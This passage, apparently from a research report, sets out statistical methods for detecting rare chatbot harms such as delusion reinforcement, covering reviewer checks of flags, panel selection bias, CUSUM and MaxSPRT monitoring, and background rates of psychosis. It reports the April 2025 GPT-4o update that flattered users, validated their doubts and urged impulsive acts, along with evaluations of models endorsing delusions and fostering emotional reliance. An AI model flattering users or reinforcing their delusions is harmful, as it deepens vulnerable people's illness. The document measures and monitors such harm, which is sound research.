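Researchers usually handle false alarms by having people read everything the detector flags, plus a random sample of what it doesn't. Reviewing the flagged cases removes most false alarms, so researchers no longer need an extremely precise estimate of specificity. They use the random sample to estimate how many cases the detector missed.

The first part is manageable for a panel. At 99% specificity, reviewers would have 106 flagged members to read about each week. At 20 minutes each, this would take 35 hours, or one full-time job. At 99.9% specificity, they would have 16 flagged members, which would take about five hours.

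A company that scanned 8 million users at 99% specificity would get about 85,000 flags, but it could estimate what share were real by reviewing a random sample of 2,000. The estimate would be accurate to within about a fifth of its value, and the review would take 17 full-time reviewers one week. At 99.9% specificity, a sample of about 200 would give the same precision, because a much larger share of the flags would be real.

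Missed cases are much harder to count. At 90% sensitivity, the detector misses fewer than one affected panel member a week on average. About one in 14,000 of the people it doesn't flag is a case, so reviewers would have to check about 42,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. The whole panel is too small for that. A company has enough users, but the review would take 14,000 hours. It would do better to sample most heavily from users who scored just below the threshold and weight the results accordingly, as in stratified sampling. It would still need to include some low-scoring users, since the detector may miss certain kinds of case entirely.

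Human review has already worked on a small scale. Two members of Moore's team read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts in the logs of the 19 harmed users. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. This removed false alarms from the published counts but couldn't recover messages that the model had missed.

Reviewers make mistakes too. When three people judged whether 20 user messages endorsed a delusion, they all agreed on only 13. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the 100 false alarms in the panel, five false cases would remain alongside the six real ones. Reviewers should judge conversations without knowing which ones the software flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists as a weakness that its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which could sway the labeller.

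A second language model could check the flags more cheaply. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about one false alarm and between five and six real cases. But the two models may well make the same mistakes. For example, if a novelist writes about a surveillance plot every evening, both models could wrongly flag the novelist as deluded week after week.

A panel's researchers can interview flagged members to establish whether they were writing fiction, joking or describing a sincere belief, and whether it has affected their lives. This is the panel's main advantage over a company that has only the text. Interviewing all 106 flagged members for an hour each would occupy about three clinicians for a week. The clinicians should also see some unflagged members so that they don't expect every interview to reveal an illness. Some people will refuse to be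 interviewed, and others will hide what they believe.

The company has the larger validation set. It can label tens of thousands of conversations and repeat the exercise whenever the detector changes, while a panel of 10,000 has only about six real cases among its flags each week. If panel members agreed, the company could run its detector on their donated conversations and compare the flags with the clinicians' findings. If one week of interviews found six real cases among 106 flags, the true share of flags that are real cases could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Later weeks would narrow that range only if they brought in people who had not been flagged before.

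## Who is missing from a panel and from platform data

Interviews with panel members can correct false alarms but can't account for people who never joined. Users in the middle of a delusion may refuse to take part, leave early or delete the relevant conversations. If they do, researchers will observe a lower rate of harmful interactions in the panel than exists among all users, even with a perfect detector.

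Let k be an affected user's chance of joining divided by anyone else's. The share of the panel that is affected is:

k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

If users affected by a rare harm join a panel k times as often as other users, a true rate of p appears in the panel as almost exactly k × p. If they join half as often, a true rate of 0.07% appears as 0.035%, whatever the size of the panel.

| Affected users' chance of joining, compared with others' | Rate in the panel | Weekly cases among 10,000 | People needed for a 95% chance of one case |
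|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 0.14% | 14 | 2,140 |
| The same | 0.07% | 7 | 4,280 |
| Half | 0.035% | 3.5 | 8,560 |
| A fifth | 0.014% | 1.4 | 21,400 |
| A tenth | 0.007% | 0.7 | 42,800 |

A larger panel finds more cases, but its estimate is still too low if affected users are less likely to join. Suppose again that they join half as often as other users. A panel of 10,000 that found four cases would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.016% to 0.10%, which includes the true rate. A panel of 137,000, which should be large enough to measure the rate to within a fifth, would find about 48 cases. Its interval would run from 0.026% to 0.046% and exclude the true rate.

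### Why size does not cure selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the "big data paradox": the more data people collect from a biased sample, the more confident they become in a wrong answer. He shows that the error of a sample average is always exactly:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome the researchers are measuring. ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having that outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to take part.

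A tiny correlation is enough to ruin a large sample. From surveys before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, the answers of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of:

n / [(N − n) × ρ²] = 2.3 million / (227.7 million × 0.000025) ≈ 400

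For a rare harm, even smaller correlations matter. If affected users join a panel of 10,000 half as often as others, ρ is about −0.00005, and the panel's estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of 4,400 users. Enlarging the panel to a million would raise that equivalent sample to about 5,700 users, and enlarging it further would not help.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with CDC's official count of US adults who had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per round overestimated it by 14. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The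 third survey had only about 1,000 respondents at a time, from a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses. It was off by about four points, and its confidence intervals contained CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same problem in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than one with 2,700.

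The Facebook survey's operators objected that they had built it to follow trends. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, argue that a biased survey can do this if the bias stays steady, and they show that its estimates rose in step with official figures in nearly every state. They also calculate that a random sample would have needed thousands of people to rank the states by uptake as well as their survey did. But Bradley and colleagues point out that the error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast uptake rose.

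A panel of chatbot users could have the same problem. If affected users always joined half as often as others, a doubling of the true rate would still double the panel's rate, from 0.035% to 0.07%. But if news coverage made affected users warier and they came to join only a quarter as often as others, the panel's rate would stay at 0.035% even though the true rate had doubled.

### Who donates

Nobody has measured k for delusion reinforcement. Studies of data donation show that most people don't donate and that donors differ from non-donors, though not always in the direction one might fear.

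People's stated willingness to donate their data is a poor predictor of whether they will. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, invited more than 900 German Facebook users to donate. About 80% said they were willing, according to *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, but only a third of those completed a donation. People who trusted researchers were more likely to complete one. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* found a correlation of only 0.28 between stated willingness and donation nine months later.

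In the October 2026 study by Sehgal and colleagues, the 425 ChatGPT users who supplied their Prolific records had a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day, and the 342 who didn't had 0.259. The two groups were also similar in age, gender, ethnicity and country. But all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, so the comparison leaves out the 2,117 eligible people who did not complete that first donation. It also didn't measure delusions, and a group of 767 would include on average only half a case of them in a given week.

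*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more information about people who decline to donate their chats. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, of whom 237 (21%) donated chats. The supplement to the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 compares donors with non-donors. People who had used chatbots for longer, told them more about themselves, were single or had lower well-being were more likely to donate. The regression table shows that heavier users were less likely to donate, with each one-point increase in intensity of use associated with 43% lower odds, but the accompanying text says they were more likely to.

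If the table is right, a panel would attract unhappy and confiding users but miss some of the heaviest users. Delusion reinforcement probably involves all three traits, so k could be above or below 1.

Donors may also differ from other people without behaving very differently online. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Ernesto de León, whose team invited about 4,600 members of a Dutch random sample to donate. Around 500 did, and they were more agreeable, less extraverted, better educated and more trusting of science than the others. Relationships between people's characteristics and their online habits were still often similar in both groups. That supports using donations to study common habits, but it doesn't help estimate the rate of a harm that would affect about three people in the whole sample.

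### Would a paranoid user join?

People who think strangers are reading their messages have an obvious reason not to send them to a university. In *Clinical Decision-Making During Psychiatric Ward Rounds*, researchers asked 138 psychiatric inpatients to take part in a recorded study, and 62 agreed. Of those who refused, 37 were sceptical of medical research and 26 were sceptical of the recording. Most of these patients had psychotic disorders.

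Other studies suggest that many such people will take part if the right person asks. For *Targeting reasoning biases in delusions*, clinicians referred 23 patients with persistent paranoid delusions. Only two declined, although the researchers couldn't reach another four. But the clinicians may well have referred the patients they expected to agree. Psychiatric patients in *‘Sick and tired’* most often refused research because they felt too tired or ill, and less often because of distrust. Many said joining would have been easier later, once they had fewer symptoms and a personal relationship with the staff.

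An online panel offers no such relationship, and its terms may also discourage people from joining. Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, found that anonymisation and explicit consent made people more willing to join, while longer storage and wider access to the data made them less willing. A standing panel that links conversations to health records needs both long storage and wide access.

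However, paranoia is only one kind of delusion, and grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones in the accounts collected by the Human Line Project. A user who believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new law of physics might gladly send the transcripts to a research group. A panel could therefore overcount grandiose delusions and undercount persecutory ones, and these errors might cancel out in the total.

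### Leaving, deleting and holding back

People at risk of psychosis are also somewhat more likely to drop out of long studies, even before they fall ill. *Association of Genetic Risk for Schizophrenia With Nonparticipation Over Time* (Martin, Tilling and colleagues, 2016) examined 7,867 children in a British study that followed families from pregnancy. A child's odds of missing a clinic visit were 14 to 16% higher for each standard deviation increase in genetic risk for schizophrenia. Most of the associations remained after the researchers adjusted for family income, education and the child's behaviour. The effect is small, but hardly any of these children were old enough to have developed the illness.

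Illness itself probably has a larger effect. In *Specialized inpatient treatment for young people with early psychosis*, about half of the 95 patients dropped out, and those who did had started with more severe positive symptoms, such as delusions and hallucinations, than those who stayed. If a third of affected panel members stopped sharing their conversations soon after falling ill, the panel's seven weekly cases would fall to fewer than five.

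Even healthy members leave quickly. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* describes a German study in which 297 of 2,318 people donated data from at least one platform. Only 95 of them donated again six months later, and young adults were the most likely to miss the second round. Facebook also changed its export format during the study, so the researchers lost an unknown number of donations from people who had followed the instructions.

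An export includes past interactions, so a member who returns after a crisis can fill the gap in their record. Panel staff should therefore keep inviting former members back and check their last uploads for signs that they were already in trouble.

An export contains only what is still in the account, and temporary chats never enter the history. The German study let donors remove individual items before uploading, and mainly first-time donors did so. Zhang and colleagues' collection tool also let people remove sensitive passages. Giving donors this choice is fair to them, and the removals barely affect a count of common topics, but a user who deletes one embarrassing conversation may have deleted the only evidence of a case.

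Most of these studies include only adults, so a panel built the same way would have missed Adam Raine. Researchers have persuaded adolescents to donate private Instagram messages, so a panel of teenagers is possible. But teenagers would usually need a parent's consent to join, and those who hide their conversations from their parents are unlikely to ask for it.

Members who stay may write differently because, like WildChat's users, they know that others will read their conversations. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with WildChat users who met the same minimum for conversations and days of activity. The donors averaged six exchanges per conversation, and the WildChat users averaged 2.6. Knowing they were observed may explain part of this difference, but the WildChat users had also been active for less than half as long on average, and people may use the two services for different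 things. A panel could test the effect of observation more directly by comparing each member's conversations in the three months before joining with those in the three months after.

### Gaps in a company's data

A company that scans its own platform doesn't have to persuade anyone to join a panel. It can also scan temporary chats, and conversations that users later delete, while it still has them. But it counts accounts instead of people, and it covers only its own platform.

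Duplicate accounts are a minor problem. If one person in ten had a second account, and affected people showed signs in only one of theirs, the rate per account would be about 9% lower than the rate per person.

Users who switch products are a bigger gap in platform data. Suppose a safer version of ChatGPT stops agreeing with delusions, and a third of affected users move to a chatbot that still agrees with them. OpenAI's measured rate of affected users would fall from 0.07% to 0.047%, even though nobody had recovered. A panel could follow these people, but only if it collected histories from every service they used.

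Panels and platform data both usually miss some conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that their ChatGPT donors don't represent people who reach AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini. Some companion apps are built on another company's model, and that model's developer may have little right to inspect what the apps' users write. The developer may also have little right to inspect conversations in business accounts, and employees may not be free to donate them. A model that runs on the user's own computer leaves no record with any company, so people who believe that technology companies are spying on them have a particular reason to choose one.

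These gaps would have to be large to change the overall rate much. If 2% of people used only hidden services and were ten times as likely as other people to be affected, the overall rate would be 0.083% instead of 0.07%. A panel's error would be much larger if affected users joined half as often as others. Hidden services matter more for finding new harms, because a harm that arose only there would not appear in any company's data.

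### What can be done

Weighting is the usual remedy, but it works only if, within each group, such as an age group, affected people are as likely to join as everyone else. If they are half as likely to join at every age, the weighted rate will still be 0.035%.

The Facebook vaccine survey had too few people without a college degree and did not weight for education, which explains part of its error. But the Census Bureau's survey did weight for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

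Weighting can help more if researchers use variables closer to the harm, such as hours of use or chatting at night, and the company publishes how common these are among all its users. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for selection with a Heckman model, a statistical model of who donates. It included age, gender, relationship status and length of use, but left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, although all three predicted donation.

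Recruiting from a random list of addresses is better, as the small vaccine survey showed, but most people still don't take part. *The Psychological and Personality-Based Underpinnings of Survey Nonresponse* (Dutwin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes AmeriSpeak, an American panel whose recruiters send repeat invitations by courier and visit some of the homes that don't reply. About 20% of households join, 77% of members stay, and 58% of those invited to the paper's survey answered it. Multiplying these rates gives a response rate of 9%.

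Dutwin and colleagues also tested whether 20 psychological traits predicted how often members answered surveys. Fourteen did, and eight still did after adjustment for age, education and other common weighting variables. Lack of trust no longer predicted response after the adjustment, which is mildly encouraging for a study of paranoia.

Cost is the main obstacle. If a panel recruited and kept members at AmeriSpeak's rates, and 11% of them donated their histories, as in the Dutch study, researchers would need to approach roughly 600,000 addresses to get 10,000 donors. They could save money by using an existing panel. The Dutch LISS panel (2026) has about 7,500 members from a random sample, lets researchers link members' answers to official registers, and has tested data donation. But if 11% of its members donated chatbot histories, the roughly 800 donors would include less than one case a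 week on average.

Clinics and families can reach people who would ignore an online advertisement. In *Further evidence of a cumulative effect of social disadvantage*, 332 of 561 patients with a first episode of psychosis (59%) agreed to take part, a far higher share than in most donation studies. Relatives may know of users who have never seen a doctor, although they can't consent on another adult's behalf. Cases found this way can't simply be added to a panel's rate, but clinics could help estimate k by inviting both affected and other patients to join the panel on the same terms. The estimate would be rough at first. If eight of 28 affected patients joined, the true share willing to join could be anywhere from 15% to 47%.

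Researchers can also check a panel against a company's published figures for common behaviour. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified their donated conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories so that others could make such comparisons. The comparison would show that a panel was unusual if the figures differed widely, but a close match would prove very little about a rare harm. If 10% of users discuss some topic, a panel of 10,000 measures that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Leaving out every affected user would change the measured share by less than 0.1 points, well within that margin.

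A company could measure k directly by sending the same invitation to users its detector had flagged and users it had not. If it invited 5,000 of each, and 5% of the flagged users and 10% of the others joined, the estimate of k would be 0.5, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.58. Researchers could then divide the panel's rate by this estimate. They would need only the totals from the company, so they would not learn who had been flagged. False alarms would distort the estimate. If two thirds of the flagged users were well, a true k of 0.5 would appear as 0.83, so clinicians would need to confirm the flags before the company sent the invitations.

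## How soon a rise in harm can be noticed

A panel that misses half of all affected users can still show that harm has doubled, as long as it keeps missing the same share. But it has to show this quickly, because companies can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a day or two. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT and withdrew the change within a week.

### The April 2025 update

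OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Flattening Flattery*, Tangermann describes a user whom the model told "you just said something deep as hell without flinching", and who then begged it to stop.

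According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when the metrics look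 good.

The A/B test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery, so adding users would not have helped. OpenAI had also trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test relied on the kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. An A/B test large enough to detect a doubling of a rare harm will still miss the increase if nobody counts the harm.

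The public noticed the flattery within days because almost everyone received it. Delusions were rarer and took much longer to recognise. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders began to receive puzzling emails in March, before the update, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that withdrawing the update restored the March version, which had its own sycophancy problems. Some of the cases reported to the Human Line Project began months later. OpenAI published its first estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania in October, about seven months after the emails.

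### Counting one week at a time

Suppose an update doubles the share of affected users from 0.07% to 0.14% a week. A panel of 10,000 would then have 14 cases a week on average, instead of seven. If researchers raise an alarm whenever they count 15 or more cases in a week, they would raise a false alarm in about 0.6% of ordinary weeks, or roughly once every three years. After the doubling, they would have a 43% chance of raising an alarm each week, and would take 2.3 weeks on average to do so.

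That would have been too slow in April 2025. The flattering version was in wide use for about four days. Even if it had doubled the daily rate of harm, the panel would have averaged about 11 cases that week, with only a 15% chance of reaching 15. The panel would also have had to collect its members' conversations that same week, whereas most donation studies collect them once.

A panel of 2,000 has an average of 1.4 cases in an ordinary week. If the alarm is set at six cases a week, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% a week, but the chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of harm in its first week is only 6 to 7%, and detection takes 15 weeks on average. Lowering the alarm to five cases raises the weekly chance of detecting the doubling to 15%, but also causes a false alarm every 70 weeks on average.

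A company does not have this difficulty, because a 1% sample of ChatGPT's weekly users would contain enough cases to show even a 5% rise in the first week.

### Adding up the evidence

Testing one week at a time wastes information. Three weeks with 12, 13 and 11 cases are good evidence of a rise when the normal number is seven, even though none reaches the threshold of 15. But researchers can't run an ordinary statistical test on the growing total every week, because repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 independent tests would have a 93% chance of producing at least one in a year. Repeated tests of the same growing total are less independent than that, but the chance of a false alarm is still far above 5%.

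Sequential tests solve this by setting the alarm level in advance for the whole series of looks. One of them, the Poisson CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the rule:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + Y_t − k)

Here Y_t is the number of cases in week t. The reference value k lies between the normal weekly number, λ₀, and the raised number that researchers want to detect, λ₁:

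k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁/λ₀)

For a rise from seven to 14, k is 10.1, which rounds to 10. A week with 12 cases then adds two to the total, a week with seven subtracts three, and the total never falls below zero. Researchers raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, which is six for both panels in the table. For the panel of 2,000, k is 2.

| Panel and test | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a doubling | Average wait after a rise of half |
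|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, alarm at 15 cases in one week | 175 weeks | 2.3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 10,000, CUSUM | 230 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 2,000, alarm at 6 cases in one week | 310 weeks | 15 weeks | 49 weeks |
| 2,000, CUSUM | 310 weeks | 7.6 weeks | 21 weeks |

In the large panel, where one week of data is often enough to detect a doubling in harm, the CUSUM barely shortens the wait. In the small panel, it halves the wait without causing more false alarms.

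Vaccine researchers use another method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink, which receives weekly data from electronic health records, applies it to all new childhood vaccines, according to Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected at the normal rate, the test calculates:

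LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

This log-likelihood ratio compares how well the normal rate and the best-fitting higher rate explain the total, so researchers don't have to guess the size of the rise in advance. If c is no higher than μ, they set the ratio to zero. For a study that ends after 100 expected cases, or about 14 weeks in a panel of 10,000, an alarm threshold of 3.95 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period.

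The table runs both tests on invented counts from a panel of 10,000, in which an update arrives at the end of week 4.

| Week | Cases | CUSUM total (alarm at 6) | MaxSPRT started at the update (alarm at 3.95) | MaxSPRT started in week 1 (alarm at 3.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
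| 7 | 11 | 6, alarm | 4.4, alarm | 2.1 |
| 8 | 14 | | | 3.8 |
| 9 | 13 | | | 5.5, alarm |

The MaxSPRT that began at the update and the CUSUM both signal after three weeks. The MaxSPRT that began in week 1 takes two weeks longer because it includes the four ordinary weeks before the update, which dilute the rise. MaxSPRT is therefore a good choice when researchers know the release date, and the CUSUM when they don't. Outsiders may well not know the date. For example, OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

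Kulldorff and Silva calculated that the MaxSPRT detects a doubling that is present from the start after an average of 9.3 expected cases. If researchers test after every case, that is about 1.3 weeks for a panel of 10,000 and 6.6 weeks for one of 2,000. Kulldorff and Silva also found that the test can detect a rise sooner if no alarm is allowed during the first few cases. Without such a rule, a single case on the first day could set off the alarm, so the alarm level has to be higher.

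The method has worked well with large populations. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on the records of about eight million insured people. The method detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no false alarms for two harmless comparison drugs.

### What can mislead the tests

Both tests need to know the normal rate, and a new panel has to estimate it. Heidema and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 200 baseline counts, which would take a weekly panel almost four years. A panel that averaged seven cases over its first ten weeks could easily have a true average of eight. An alarm at 15 would then sound by chance every 58 weeks on average, instead of every 175. Researchers can raise the alarm level to allow for this uncertainty, but they will then notice real rises later. That delay can be acceptable. Heidema and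 colleagues made this adjustment for reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, from a sentinel network of travel clinics, and detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm.

The normal rate can also drift. Early in the Vaccine Safety Datalink's work, a trial run suggested that an older whooping cough vaccine caused fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved. In chatbot data, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. An alarm could therefore reflect a real change in the chatbot's behaviour even without a new model.

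Late data cause a different problem. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that sequential tests assume the data from earlier looks stay the same. If panel members upload March's conversations in May, the count for March changes after the researchers have tested it. The researchers could wait a fixed number of weeks before counting, but that would delay the alarm.

The most serious difficulty for a panel is that the same people may be affected week after week, while both tests treat each week's cases as independent of the last. If the affected users stayed affected all year, nearly one random panel in ten would by chance contain at least 11 of them. In such a panel, the CUSUM would count the same people again each week, add at least one to its total each time, and raise the alarm by the sixth week, although nothing had changed.

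Counting only new cases avoids this but leaves far fewer cases to count. If episodes last ten weeks, a panel of 10,000 has about 0.7 new cases a week, and the MaxSPRT would take 13 weeks on average to detect a doubling. Counting everyone who is currently ill wouldn't be much quicker, because the number would take ten weeks to climb from 7 to 14 as the extra cases accumulated.

### Using flattery as a warning sign

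A panel could detect a rise much faster if it tracked a common behavior. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's replies contain flattery. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers need only about 80 replies from before an update and 80 from after it, each from a different user. With 6,500 replies from each period, they would have the same chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 22%. A panel that received its members' conversations every day might have detected the effect of the April update on the first day.

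Flattery and delusion reinforcement don't always rise and fall together, which weakens this proxy. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same conversations by giving real chats from harmed users to a range of models and grading the new replies. In the table, "delusional" replies include those that endorse a user's delusion.

| Source of the replies | Delusional | Sycophantic |
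|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (older) | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.4 (newer) | 15.6% | about 21% |

Researchers who watched only sycophancy would have noticed that GPT-4o was worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but would have seen no difference between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 gave half as many delusional replies. A proxy such as sycophancy can also fall while the harm continues. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, a panel's flattery rate would probably have dropped within a day, but researchers would have learned nothing from that about users who had already become deluded with the March version.

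A sudden rise in flattery is therefore a good reason to read conversations and interview panel members immediately, but a fall in flattery doesn't show that users are safer.

### Testing the model without waiting for users

Researchers can test a new model on the day it is released, and a company can test it before then, so neither has to wait for anyone to be harmed.

DelusionEval, published in August 2026, used conversations from 18 of the harmed users whose logs its research group had studied earlier. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages that showed harmful behaviour. At each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote one reply. The next test went back to the original conversation, so a bad reply never influenced what the user wrote afterwards. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the replies for 16 behaviours.

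Every model Moore and colleagues tested gave fewer delusional replies than the original chatbots, but the test probably makes the models look too safe. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies whose model was known, yet its rate of delusional replies fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when the researchers ran it again. Some of that fall was inevitable, because they had selected conversations that went badly and a second attempt would often go better. The rest may come from features of ChatGPT that the test left out, such as its memory of earlier chats. The researchers say the test may underestimate how often such replies occur in real use.

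Short extracts also understate the problem. When 350 earlier messages were added, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The test was possible only because 18 people who had already been harmed shared their conversations. It can quickly show whether a new model repeats a known harm, but it is poorly suited to finding new harms.

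Automated tests usually reach a model through its API, the connection that programmers use, while most people use the app or website. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference matters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. A language model played a user with conspiracy theories or signs of psychosis in 56 20-turn conversations. For half of the conversations, research assistants copied the messages by hand into ChatGPT's ordinary interface.

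GPT-4o scored almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, on a combined measure of flattery, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice. GPT-5 scored somewhat worse on the website. An API test could therefore overstate the danger of one model and understate that of the next. GPT-4o still scored three times as badly as GPT-5 on the website, which matched the general trend in DelusionEval.

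The API's behaviour also changed while the model's name stayed the same. In August 2025, a test of GPT-5 found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts and found the reverse. Test results can evidently go out of date within two months, so researchers would have to repeat the tests regularly. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues was too small and laborious for that, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. It also used temporary chats, which excluded any effect of memory.

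OpenAI's method of simulating a release on past conversations, published in July 2026, is closer to ordinary use than the other two tests and covers a far wider range of users. It can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, but only above a certain frequency. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were poor for the two categories closest to delusion reinforcement: replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot.

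| Kind of reply, per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The simulation predicted a small fall in both, but both rose. The first rise could be chance, since the GPT-5.2 rate is based on only about seven replies, but the second is too large to be chance. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming nothing would change, although they did better where rates changed a lot. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they expect to reduce.

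The simulation also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and users who had not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Outsiders can run a weaker version on the public WildChat conversations, which predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

OpenAI found the rise in emotional reliance by grading real conversations from the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release. A panel of 10,000 people contributing one reply each could not have detected it, because the panel would yield, on average, about one reply showing emotional reliance with GPT-5.2 and three with GPT-5.4. With 100 replies from each member, those numbers would rise to about 126 and 321, enough to detect the change even if many came from the same people. But the panel would need to receive the conversations within days and use a detector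 that rarely flagged ordinary replies as harmful.

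## Telling harm from illness that would have come anyway

A sudden rise in emotional reliance after an update is good evidence that the chatbot's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone ill. Some people develop psychosis or attempt suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many such users by coincidence.

### How many cases to expect by chance

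Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled earlier research and estimated that 26.6 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder each year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). At that rate, the number of new cases each week among 800 million ChatGPT users would be:

800 million × (26.6/100,000) / 52 ≈ 4,100

Nearly all of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they fell ill, even if it had no effect on them. Similarly, if 10 in every 100,000 users died by suicide each year, that would be about 1,500 deaths a week.

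The figure of 4,100 is rough. Of the 177 studies in the review, 140 came from Europe and only two from Africa. Studies based on population registers also found about 2.5 times as much schizophrenia as studies that counted people arriving at a clinic or hospital. Rates also differ by age and sex. In one set of primary care records in *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis*, the yearly rate was 96 per 100,000 among men aged about 21 to 40, and 21 per 100,000 among women aged about 63 to 81. If chatbot users are younger than average, researchers should expect more cases by chance.

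The background rate of psychotic disorders also changes over time. In Ontario, it rose from 62.5 to 99.7 per 100,000 among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*. Among people aged 21 to 50, it was stable or fell, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026). ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so it can't explain most of the rise in the younger group. A researcher who only compared teenagers before and after chatbots arrived could easily blame chatbots for a trend that began decades earlier.

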